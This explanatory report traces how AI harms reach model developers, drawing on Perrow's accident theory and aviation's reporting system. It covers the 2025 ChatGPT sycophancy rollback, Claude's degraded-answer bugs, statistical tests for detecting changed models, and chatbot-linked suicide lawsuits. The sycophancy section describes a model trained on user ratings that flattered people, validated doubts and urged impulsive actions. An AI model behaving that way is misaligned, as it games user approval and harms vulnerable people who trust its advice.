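# How Reports of AI Harm Reach, or Fail to Reach, the Developers of the Models

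## How harm reports make an industry safer, and when they fail

A harm report is any account through which an industry learns that it has hurt someone, or nearly has. It can come from a victim, a worker, an accident investigator, a journalist or a court. Airlines and aircraft makers have spent decades building ways to collect and act on these reports, while merchant shipping has moved more slowly. The task is newer for artificial intelligence, where a few companies train the large models and many other businesses build them into products. When one of those products injures a person, the company that trained the model may never hear of it.

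The sociologist Charles Perrow supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of risky technologies such as nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships and dams that grew out of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The book is famous for its claim that some accidents are "normal", meaning that when many parts can interact in unforeseen ways and processes run too fast to interrupt, small failures will occasionally combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. Perrow thought most accidents, however, come from ordinary failures that somebody could have prevented. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, these accidents persist because managers press for output, investigators often have a stake in the findings, and the public bears much of the damage.

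### Error-inducing and error-avoiding industries

Perrow called merchant shipping an error-inducing system, meaning that its structure and incentives make mistakes more likely and learning from them harder. Civil aviation was his main example of the opposite, an error-avoiding system (some of his readers write "error-reducing"), whose structure rewards people for finding and correcting mistakes.

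The machinery doesn't explain the difference. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), a reader's transcription of passages from the later edition, outlines Perrow's chart of technologies. The chart places aircraft beside nuclear plants among the complex systems and marine transport on the simpler side. Complexity alone would suggest that ships are easier to run safely.

Perrow's account of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* gives a better idea of what goes wrong. An experienced and meticulous captain was bound for an oil terminal in Wales. British Petroleum's agent had told him that if he missed the high tide, he would have to wait five days for the next suitable one. He took a shortcut through the Scilly Isles at full speed to save about six hours, met fishing boats, turned late, and found that the ship didn't respond to the wheel because he had left the steering on automatic. About 100,000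 tons of oil went into the sea. The captain made mistakes, and Perrow doesn't claim to know why he made them all. But the schedule had left him no time to recover from any of them, and telling the next captain to be more careful wouldn't change the schedule. The National Academies' *A Human Systems Perspective on Marine Navigation and Piloting* similarly concludes that the traditional way of organising command on a ship makes human error more likely.

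Perrow argues that the shipping industry left such things alone for so long in large part because of who the victims are. *Why Ships Keep Crashing*, a discussion on an online forum for mariners, paraphrases his comparison with aviation. Airline pilots have a strong union, and members of Congress fly. After a plane crash, it is easy to establish who died and who was responsible, the families can readily go to court, and frightened passengers can stop buying tickets. Influential people do not sail on Liberian tankers, and the identifiable victims of shipping accidents tend to be low-status sailors with weak unions or none. Oil and chemical spills harm anonymous people at random, and the effects may take a long time to show.

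Some of the mariners objected. One pointed out that the truly rich use private jets, and another said that freight pilots still fly aircraft that badly need repairs. Both points seem fair, and they suggest that Perrow's description fits scheduled passenger airlines better than flying in general. The comparison also covers just two industries, which differ in many other ways. Ships spend most of their time in international waters, where, as the Harvard International Review's *Adrift, Alone, and Far from Home* explains, no single country has the jurisdiction to enforce safety at work. The same article cites an estimate of about 2,000 seafarers' deaths a year and adds that many more deaths and injuries go unreported. This underreporting makes it hard for the industry to learn from them, whatever the social standing of the crew.

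There is more direct evidence that victims' lack of power can distort what an industry learns. For the first edition of his book, Perrow relied on reports of ship accidents by the US Coast Guard and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. His student Leo Tasca later compared the official findings on four collisions with court records from the lawsuits that followed. In all four, the official probable cause left out or neglected the facts that would have made the shipowner liable, and those who had suffered the damage won in court. Perrow's 1999 edition attributes the bias to a shortage of strong organised interests around shipping, and he expected less of it in the NTSB's air crash investigations. The sample is small, and all four cases involved damages large enough to be worth a lawsuit, so the study can't show how investigators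 treated less costly accidents. Still, the NTSB investigated both ship and aircraft accidents, which makes it hard to blame the result on a lack of investigators. In a later article, Perrow called for a larger role for outside parties in accident investigations and for organisations to reward people who contribute reports of errors.

### Four classes of victim

Perrow sorted victims by how close they stand to the system that hurts them. Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), written for a university course, describes the four classes:

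- Operators run the system. Perrow also included other workers on the site. Operators usually get the blame, often while working under pressure that makes it hard to follow every rule and keep the job.
- Users include the passengers on a ship or the driver delivering to a chemical plant. They take part more or less by choice but control nothing.
- Bystanders have no part in the system at all, like people on the ground where an airliner comes down.
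- Future generations, including children not yet born at the time, suffer from toxic chemicals or radiation and get no benefit from whatever released them.

The scheme carries over to AI with some adjustment. Someone talking to a chatbot is a user. A woman whose photograph a stranger feeds into an image generator is a bystander, and so is an applicant whose CV an employer's software rejects. The difference matters for reporting because a user has an account, a record of the conversation and a button for complaints, while a bystander may have none of these and may not know that a model was involved. CAIDA, a research group that studies the internet, applied Perrow's classes to computer networks and counted future users in the class of future generations. On that reading, the class would include someone who, three years from now, runs a program with a security flaw that a model wrote today.

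Perrow deliberately excluded everyday pollution, because a factory that releases its usual fumes is working normally and has had no accident. Quite a lot of AI harm may be of this sort. Screening software that rejects the same kind of applicant every day has not broken down, so no single event would trigger an alarm.

### How aviation learns of its errors

Aviation gets some of its safety information from crashes and far more from events in which nobody was hurt. In the United States, the NTSB investigates, and the separate Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules. The NTSB can only recommend changes, but it is free to criticise the FAA. In 2025 the NTSB adopted 1,436 investigative reports, up 18% over 2024, and issued 131 new safety recommendations, 14 of them urgent. One investigation covered the collision of an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional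 jet near Washington on January 29, 2025, which killed all 67 people aboard. The investigators found that the problem extended beyond the two crews, because the design of the airspace around the airport posed an intolerable risk to safety.

Flight recorders make such findings easier. An airliner carries one device that stores readings such as speed, altitude and the position of the controls, and another that stores the sound in the cockpit. Together they give investigators a record that nobody composed after the event. (Many large ships now carry a comparable device, so a recorder alone does not make an industry error-avoiding.)

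Crashes are too rare for an industry to learn everything it needs from them. Commercial airliners worldwide had about 110 accidents a year from 2020 through 2024, about 12 of them fatal, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026). So aviation also collects reports of near misses. The main American channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the FAA. It was created because a warning didn't reach the people who needed it.

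On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone aboard. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines.

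The FAA had already tried a reporting scheme in the late 1960s, but pilots and controllers didn't support it. They had reason to be cautious, since the agency asking them to report their mistakes could also suspend their licences. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the American aircraft owners' and pilots' association AOPA, quotes the FAA's admission that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA, which doesn't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports, and the system opened in April 1976.

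The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone may report a hazard to NASA. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the sender and mails it back as a receipt, without keeping a copy. Its analysts also remove anything else that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to seek the reports or use them for enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes and accidents, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names still attached.

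The reporter also gets something in return. If the FAA learns of a violation from some other source, it may still make a finding against the person, but it will impose no fine or suspension on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

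According to Perrow's book, NASA's aviation reporting system received more than 4,000 reports a year. In 2025 it averaged 11,000 a month, according to AIN (2025), an aviation news service. In April 2026 NASA said it usually received more than 10,000 a month, though it had received only 8,846 in February. Since 1976 NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and used them to issue about 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports, to organisations able to fix the problem. More than half of February's reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, who could recognise what they had seen and describe it in technical terms, as few victims of a faulty AI product could.

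NASA credits the reports with a part in several aviation reforms, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars unnecessary talk and tasks at critical stages of a flight. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system prevented. The number of reports does not measure the number of errors either. AIN reported that when reports to a separate programme for charter operators dipped in 2025, the foundation that runs it offered several possible explanations, including better safety and employees no longer taking part.

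### Five links between a harm and a developer

For AI, the developer is the firm that trained the model. The deployer is the firm, agency or person that puts the model to use, often inside another product. The feedback channel is the whole path by which a harm becomes known to the developer and gives it reason to change something. It has five links:

1. Someone notices the harm.
2. Someone connects it to AI.
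3. Someone traces it to a particular model and version.
4. Someone reports it to the developer.
5. The developer acts on it.

Tracing a harm to a particular model is difficult because models change. Many developers offer snapshots, fixed and dated versions that a customer can request by name, but a customer who asks only for the newest version may get a different model next month. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own machines and modify them. People also make derivatives by further training, merging or compressing existing models, and they may not say which models they started from.

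In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain offers an app that answers questions about medicines, which a software firm built on a large developer's model. The app wrongly tells a customer that two of her drugs are safe together, and she feels faint for a week and blames the heat. If her doctor spots the interaction, the customer may say that the pharmacy advised her, without mentioning the app. If the pharmacy investigates, the software firm may already have moved to a newer snapshot of the model. If the firm identifies the old snapshot, it may correct its own instructions to the model and see no reason to tell the developer.

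Older industries have lost news of harm at the same points. Petrochemical companies hand some of their most dangerous work to small contractors, and Perrow's 1999 edition describes how the contractors' deaths end up in a general statistical category that nobody can tie to the petrochemical industry, let alone to one company. A deployer can come between a harm and a developer in much the same way. The book also describes a case where the news arrived but changed nothing. In the 1960s, the US Army pumped contaminated water from a weapons plant into a two-mile-deep well near Denver. Earthquakes began six weeks later and soon came almost daily. Within a year people suspected the well, but the army denied that it could be the cause and kept pumping.

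Losses at each step of the reporting process add up quickly. Suppose people notice 50% of harms, connect 40% of those to AI, trace 30% of those to a model and report 50% of those to the developer. Out of 100 harms, 50 are noticed, 20 are connected to AI, 6 are traced to a model and 3 are reported. If the developer acts on one report in three, only one of the 100 harms leads to a change. One reform can do little by itself. In this example, a law that made deployers pass on every harm they had traced would raise the number of reports from 3 to 6, because the other 94 harms were never traced to a model.

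The percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain because unnoticed harms can't be counted. They can be multiplied here because each applies only to the harms that made it through the previous step. Measuring each link across all harms and then multiplying the averages would give the wrong result, because the links are not independent. A harm that is easy to notice is often easy to trace and report as well.

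Suppose that 50 of the 100 harms are conspicuous, with an 80% chance of passing each of the four steps, and the other 50 are obscure, with a 10% chance at each. On average, the developer will hear of about 20 conspicuous harms (0.8 to the fourth power is 0.41, and 41% of 50 is about 20) and 0.005 obscure ones. Using the average chance at each step, 45%, would give an estimate of only about 4 harms in total (0.45 to the fourth power is about 0.04, and 4% of 100 is 4). Because almost all the reports it receives are about conspicuous harms, the developer could easily conclude that the obscure ones don't happen.

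The arithmetic also gives every report equal weight, although some are more useful than others. A careful account of the single near miss six weeks before the TWA crash might have been enough to prevent the crash if other airlines had received it. A thousand complaints that a chatbot "gave bad advice" could teach a developer less than one case with the full conversation, the model version and a medical record. Some cases also skip links in the chain. A reporter or a lawyer can carry a case the whole way, and a developer can find a problem in its own records before anyone complains.

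### Two expectations for AI

Perrow's comparison suggests that AI will turn out like shipping. Many of AI's harms are spread across victims who each lose a little, so no one sees the total. Some are delayed, and many are hard to trace because a deployer stands between the victim and the developer or someone has modified the model. Whether influential people share the risk depends on the product. Legislators and executives use the same chatbots as everyone else, but they seldom apply for warehouse jobs through automated screening, and they don't live where air strikes land. Whether victims can get into court, which Perrow thought important, depends on laws that are still developing.

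The opposite expectation is that AI can do better than aviation. Many developers host their models, so that the model runs on the developer's servers and customers reach it over the internet. Such a developer can keep usage logs, records of what users asked and what the model answered, for every use. Investigators usually turn to an aircraft's recorders after something has gone wrong. Usage logs also cover all the occasions when nothing did, and that could fill a gap in ordinary accident investigation. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators blame whatever conditions they find after an accident without checking the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. A developer with complete logs could make that check. It could also correct the fault everywhere at once, whereas an airline's mechanics have to visit each aircraft. (Customers who asked for a particular snapshot would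 keep the old behaviour until the developer withdrew it.)

This is a claim about what developers could do. A log is useful only if the developer keeps it and someone examines it, and privacy promises may limit both. A log also usually doesn't show what the person did after the conversation, which matters a great deal in the cases of suicide. Because a developer can change every copy at once, a faulty change affects everyone immediately. None of the advantages apply to an open-weight model running on someone else's machine, because the developer has no log to read and can't recall the copy.

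The two things to compare across cases are therefore how the developer learned of the harm and how long it took to change something. The comparison with shipping holds if developers learned of harms mainly through lawsuits and the press, months or years late. If they mostly found the harm in their own logs and corrected it within days, Perrow's pessimism about diffuse and delayed harms would need revising, at least for models that developers host themselves.

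## Two faulty model updates in 2025: ChatGPT's flattery and Claude's degraded answers

Developers should find it easiest to learn of faults in products they host themselves. In 2025 two of the largest developers each made such a product worse by changing it, and later published accounts of what went wrong. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and withdrew it within about five days. Anthropic took a month to fix the earliest of three bugs that made its Claude models' answers worse. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which had obvious reasons to make themselves look good but also admitted some embarrassing facts that no outsider could have discovered.

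### ChatGPT's flattery, April 2025

In the spring of 2025, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI had launched GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in May 2024 and kept changing it under the same name. The company had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since the launch, according to its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

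OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like it when a chatbot agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that looked good individually had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The company published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

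Feedback from the buttons went straight into training. Someone whom the model has just encouraged in a bad decision is satisfied for the moment and may well press thumbs-up. If they do, the developer receives a harmful answer marked as a good one.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested the model offline on fixed sets of questions. It also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results of both were generally good. None of the tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

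The A/B test was a weaker check than it looked because it relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, and the model had just been trained to earn thumbs-up ratings. A model that had learned to please people too much would probably do well on such a test.

The fault then became public very quickly:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began to release the update, and it finished on Friday. The entry for April 25 in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* promised better use of memory and better problem-solving in science and mathematics. It also mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive.
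- By Saturday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the model "glazes too much", slang for flattery, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) recorded. Complaints spread on social media.
- On Sunday, after two days of watching early use and user feedback, OpenAI decided that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation.
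- On Monday, April 28, it began to restore the previous version. This took about 24 hours, and paying users were the last to get it back.

A developer can change a system prompt quickly, but doing so has a limited effect. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, pointed out at the time that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights (the numbers that training sets), and nobody can simply switch it off.

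OpenAI's account doesn't separate what the company saw in its own data from what it read in complaints, so it is unclear whether OpenAI found the fault through its logs or through the public. The episode does suggest why the correction was fast. A huge number of people encountered the same fault in the same weekend, and they could show it with a screenshot. Altman had announced the update himself, so users knew what to blame. OpenAI also had the old version ready to restore.

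Much of the public complaint was about an annoying tone. OpenAI described a more serious problem, saying the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. People who receive such responses are less likely to post screenshots of them as a joke, and some families have since linked deaths to long conversations with GPT-4o. The speed of the April rollback is therefore a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would hear of those harms.

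### Claude's degraded answers, August and September 2025

In April 2024 some users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2024) recorded a reply from Jason Clinton of Anthropic, who said that the model was a file that never changed, that every server ran the same software, and that he couldn't see anywhere for drift to happen. Whether or not he was right about Claude 3, three bugs in 2025 showed that answers can get worse while the file stays the same. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes the bugs, all of which were in the systems that run the model.

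| Fault | What went wrong | Models and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts | Sonnet 4, from August 5; Anthropic corrected the routing on September 4 and finished the rollout on September 18 |
| Output corruption | Misconfigured servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens (words or parts of words) that should almost never appear | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, August 25–28; Sonnet 4, August 25 to September 2 |
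| Token-selection bug | The software sometimes lost the most likely next token before choosing one | Haiku 3.5, until September 4; Opus 3, until September 12; possibly some of Sonnet 4 |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error was rarer for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

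The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same person's follow-up messages would probably go there too. One programmer could keep getting degraded answers while a colleague using the same model for the same work noticed nothing. The colleague's experience would then seem to refute any complaint the first programmer made.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a bug could spoil some steps of a task without changing the final score. The tests also didn't run continuously on the servers customers were using, and a test that reaches a healthy server can't detect a routing error.

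User reports were confusing as well. Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer were a sign of output corruption, but suddenly worse code could have come from any of the three bugs. The bugs overlapped in time and affected different models and platforms at different rates, so the complaints together looked like random, inconsistent decline. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but Anthropic's staff had no clear way to connect online reports with recent changes to its systems and didn't immediately see the link.

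The token-selection bug was particularly hard to reproduce. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and chooses among the most likely ones. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find them, which returned completely wrong results for certain combinations of settings. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers had added a workaround for what looked like a smaller problem, and it happened to hide this one. They removed the workaround on August 26, believing they had fixed the cause. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran beforehand and even on whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

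Anthropic's internal privacy controls also limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't examine many of the failures they were trying to reproduce. This seriously weakens the hope that developers with complete logs could do better than aviation. There are good reasons for the restriction, since people tell chatbots things they wouldn't want an engineer to read, but it means that a developer may depend on users to hand over the evidence. A user who submits the faulty conversation gives the company much more to work with than one who writes on social media that Claude has become stupid.

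In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked the community for detailed reports that helped it find the bugs. It wrote in the September 9 entry that it had opened an investigation the week before. By then, the routing error had been active for about four weeks. For most of that time it affected fewer than one request in a hundred, and Anthropic identified it only after the share rose sharply.

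Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on its live systems and better tools for investigating complaints. Mike Hearn, a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), noted the apparent lack of unit tests (small automatic checks of individual pieces of software) and complained that Anthropic simply planned to rely more on evaluations. His criticism seems fair for the token-selection bug, which lay in one identifiable operation, but a unit test of that operation wouldn't have caught the routing error.

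### How silent updates break attribution

A silent update is a change to a model, or to how a company runs it, that the company doesn't tell users about. The flattery update was a borderline case because OpenAI announced a change but left out the important part. Silent updates make it hard to establish which model was responsible for a given behavior.

Suppose that ChatGPT gave someone dangerous encouragement on Saturday, April 26, and she repeated the question the following Wednesday to show a friend. By then OpenAI had restored the previous version, which might have answered sensibly. Her complaint would list the model as "GPT-4o", the name the screen still showed, although it now referred to a different model. Unless she had noted the date, nobody could tell which version had given the advice. Chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so failing to reproduce an answer would prove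 little even if the model hadn't changed.

Businesses that build on a model can avoid this problem by requesting a snapshot, such as the GPT-4o of August 6, 2024. In 2025 they could also use the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to whatever version ChatGPT was using. During the flattery episode, the trade press gave different impressions of whether developers had the update. The Decoder wrote that the "latest" name continued to point to the newest ChatGPT model, while Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) reported that the update was not yet available to developers outside ChatGPT. A software firm investigating a customer's complaint that weekend would have had to guess which version it was using. OpenAI still offered such a name in the autumn of 2026, when its developer changelog listed a model with the warning that it would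 regularly update the underlying snapshot.

A dated snapshot doesn't fix everything either, because a model's answers can change while its version name stays the same. Anthropic's bugs changed the answers without changing the weights, and a new system prompt can do the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, ran on X with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

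AI companies also withdraw old versions of their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed several older models from ChatGPT, and thousands of users reportedly objected. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Altman restored GPT-4o for paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any later removal. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which connects other companies' software to its models, but few ordinary users would know how.

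OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, and existing conversations automatically continued with newer models. Someone who reopens one of those conversations to ask why ChatGPT gave certain advice will get a reply from a model that didn't give it. OpenAI may well keep the retired weights, but a victim who wants to test them has to ask the company she is complaining about for access.

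### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

Users have long complained that chatbots get worse, and an early attempt to test such a complaint showed how easily the testing can go wrong. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The result that drew the most attention came from asking each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

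Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, noticed that all 500 numbers were prime. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, they argued that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". On a test with only primes, the March version would therefore get nearly full marks and the June version almost none, even though neither could distinguish primes from composites. When the researchers tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared, according to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023).

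Chen and colleagues later revised the test to include 500 primes and 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in the March version to 51.1% in the June version, which is about as accurate as random guessing. The prompt had told the model to reason step by step, and the March version did so in answers averaging 638 characters. The June version mostly skipped the reasoning, and its answers averaged about four characters. Without that instruction, the scores were much closer, at 59.6% and 51.0%.

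So the March version seems to have done more than guess, at least when it reasoned, and Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the original test greatly exaggerated the change. In an October 2023 summary, they maintained that there was no evidence of lost capability, only of different behaviour, and that slightly different prompts might bring the capability back (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). That distinction matters for judging how good a model is, but it is less reassuring to a business whose old prompt has stopped working.

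OpenAI openly offered the two snapshots as different versions, so the study doesn't show that a model changed secretly. The argument could make progress only because others could still test both versions.

### How outsiders can test whether a model has changed

Users normally see only a model's answers, and these vary from one attempt to the next. Comparing two answers is therefore useless, but comparing two large sets of answers can work. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test for any API:

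1. The tester chooses some prompts, such as 25 unfinished passages from Wikipedia.
2. She collects a reference sample, for example ten answers to each prompt from a copy of the model that she knows to be genuine. Downloaded weights don't change, so they make a good reference for an open-weight model. For a closed model, she needs answers that she collected from the same API earlier.
3. She collects the same number of answers from the API that she wants to check, with the same settings.
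4. She scores how similar any two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
5. She calculates the distance between the samples: the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the API sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two.
6. She shuffles all the answers, divides them at random into two new groups and calculates the distance again. She does this many times. If fewer than 1% of the shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, she concludes that the API is serving something different.

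Suppose two reference answers match in 12 positions on average, two API answers match in 14, and a reference answer and an API answer match in 10. The distance is 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both samples came from the same model, all three averages would be about the same and the distance would be close to zero. The shuffling shows how far from zero the distance tends to be by chance.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered on purpose. It had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it caught a typical alteration about three times in four. They then checked 31 versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models that nine companies were selling access to in the summer of 2024. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test found that 11 of the 31 versions, including all of Perplexity's, differed from the weights Meta had published. Some differed from the original as much as a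 different model would. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication. The data are public, so others can check them.

The test has important weaknesses. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on smaller models that the researchers had compressed to save memory. Its detection rate stayed below 20% and was usually around 5%, about the false-alarm rate expected of such a test. The paper also found that different software could make two copies of the same model look different. This is a problem for someone who wants to prove that a provider has cheated, but it matters less to a user, since Claude's bugs were differences in software too.

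Rare faults are even harder to detect. In the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two from the wrong servers (0.8%), too few to stand out among the other 248. In the worst hour it would have contained about 40. Because Claude's weights aren't public, the tester would also have needed a sample from before August 5 for comparison. Someone who starts investigating after an injury usually has no such sample, unless somebody else was already collecting answers.

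Continuously monitoring a model for changes has become much cheaper. Chauvin and colleagues send a model the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens, which measure how likely the model was to produce each one. These values vary slightly between requests, so the researchers average them over many requests and use a permutation test to check whether the averages have changed. In their experiments, this method could detect a single step of further training. At one OpenAI model's prices, hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

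The researchers monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve particular models) from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might have expected to stay the same. They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which is some evidence that OpenAI's fixed versions don't change. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and two said they couldn't share details. No one outside the companies can therefore say how many of the changes were harmless maintenance.

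Only 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, return log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids the need for them by looking for prompts on which two possible next tokens are almost tied. A tiny change in the model can shift which token is more likely, so the tester only needs to count how often each one comes out. The prompts have to suit each model, and the tester may need to find new ones after a change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of prompts for every model and adds up the evidence as it arrives, so monitoring can run indefinitely.

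All these methods can show that something changed and roughly when, but not what changed or whether it hurt anyone. A recorded change on the day of a bad answer could still help a victim, because it would give her a specific question to ask the developer.

### Whether disclosure has improved

Developers now say more about their updates than they did in 2024. That August, OpenAI jokingly described a change to GPT-4o as "Bug fixes and performance improvements", and said it didn't yet have a good way to measure and explain such differences. After the flattery episode, it promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release.

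OpenAI has kept part of this promise. Its release notes for 2026 describe quite small changes, such as a March update to make GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasing phrases at the end of its answers. But the entries for that year's Instant model updates read mostly like advertisements, listing improvements but no limitations. An entry dated February 4, 2026, explains that OpenAI had reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time on January 10, and had accidentally also reduced it for customers who had chosen the "Extended" setting to make the model think longer. Those customers got less thinking time than before for 25 days, and the notes have no separate entry for January 10.

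OpenAI caught one fault through its own automated monitoring. In June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, a smaller model, after less than a week because the monitoring had detected more content flags. This worked because OpenAI already had flags to count, whereas before April 2025 it had no release test for flattery. The note about the withdrawal is a single sentence and doesn't explain what the flagged content was.

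Anthropic published another detailed account in April 2026, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, and much of it is familiar. The company had made three changes to Claude Code:

- On March 4 it reduced the default amount of reasoning, and told users so in the product. It reversed the decision on April 7 after complaints.
- On March 26 it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so that Claude seemed forgetful. It fixed this on April 10.
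- On April 16 it told Claude to write shorter answers, which hurt the quality of its code. It withdrew the instruction on April 20.

The changes again reached different users at different times and looked like a general decline. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use of the product reproduced the problems at first. Many employees were using a different build from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the deletion bug. Anthropic credited users who had submitted feedback or posted examples that others could reproduce. Seven months after promising more sensitive evaluations, it still relied on its customers to notice problems. Many of those customers were programmers, who are unusually good at describing software faults and drawing attention to them online.

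Developers may also choose to keep some changes quiet. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, an online essay, quotes Anthropic's description of measures that make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping to develop competing frontier models. The measures can alter the user's prompt or the model's internal workings without switching to a different model. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to the essay, people across the AI community outside the company were outraged. Anthropic had described the policy in general terms, but a customer who received a worse answer couldn't easily tell whether the cause was a safeguard, a bug or chance. A statistical test would be unlikely to help, because at a rate of 0.03%, 250 random requests would usually include none that triggered the safeguard, and passages from Wikipedia would probably never trigger it.

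## Suicides and delusions after long conversations with chatbots

The users who complained about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 had seen it themselves, but when someone dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot, the family may not know about the conversations. Most of the public evidence about these cases comes from lawsuits, so much of it is one side's account. None of the suits described here has yet led to a court finding that a chatbot caused a death.

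### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been using Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had sexualised conversations with one playing a *Game of Thrones* character. In October 2024, more than seven months after his death, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which now employs both founders.

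The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the family would have a case if its allegations were true.

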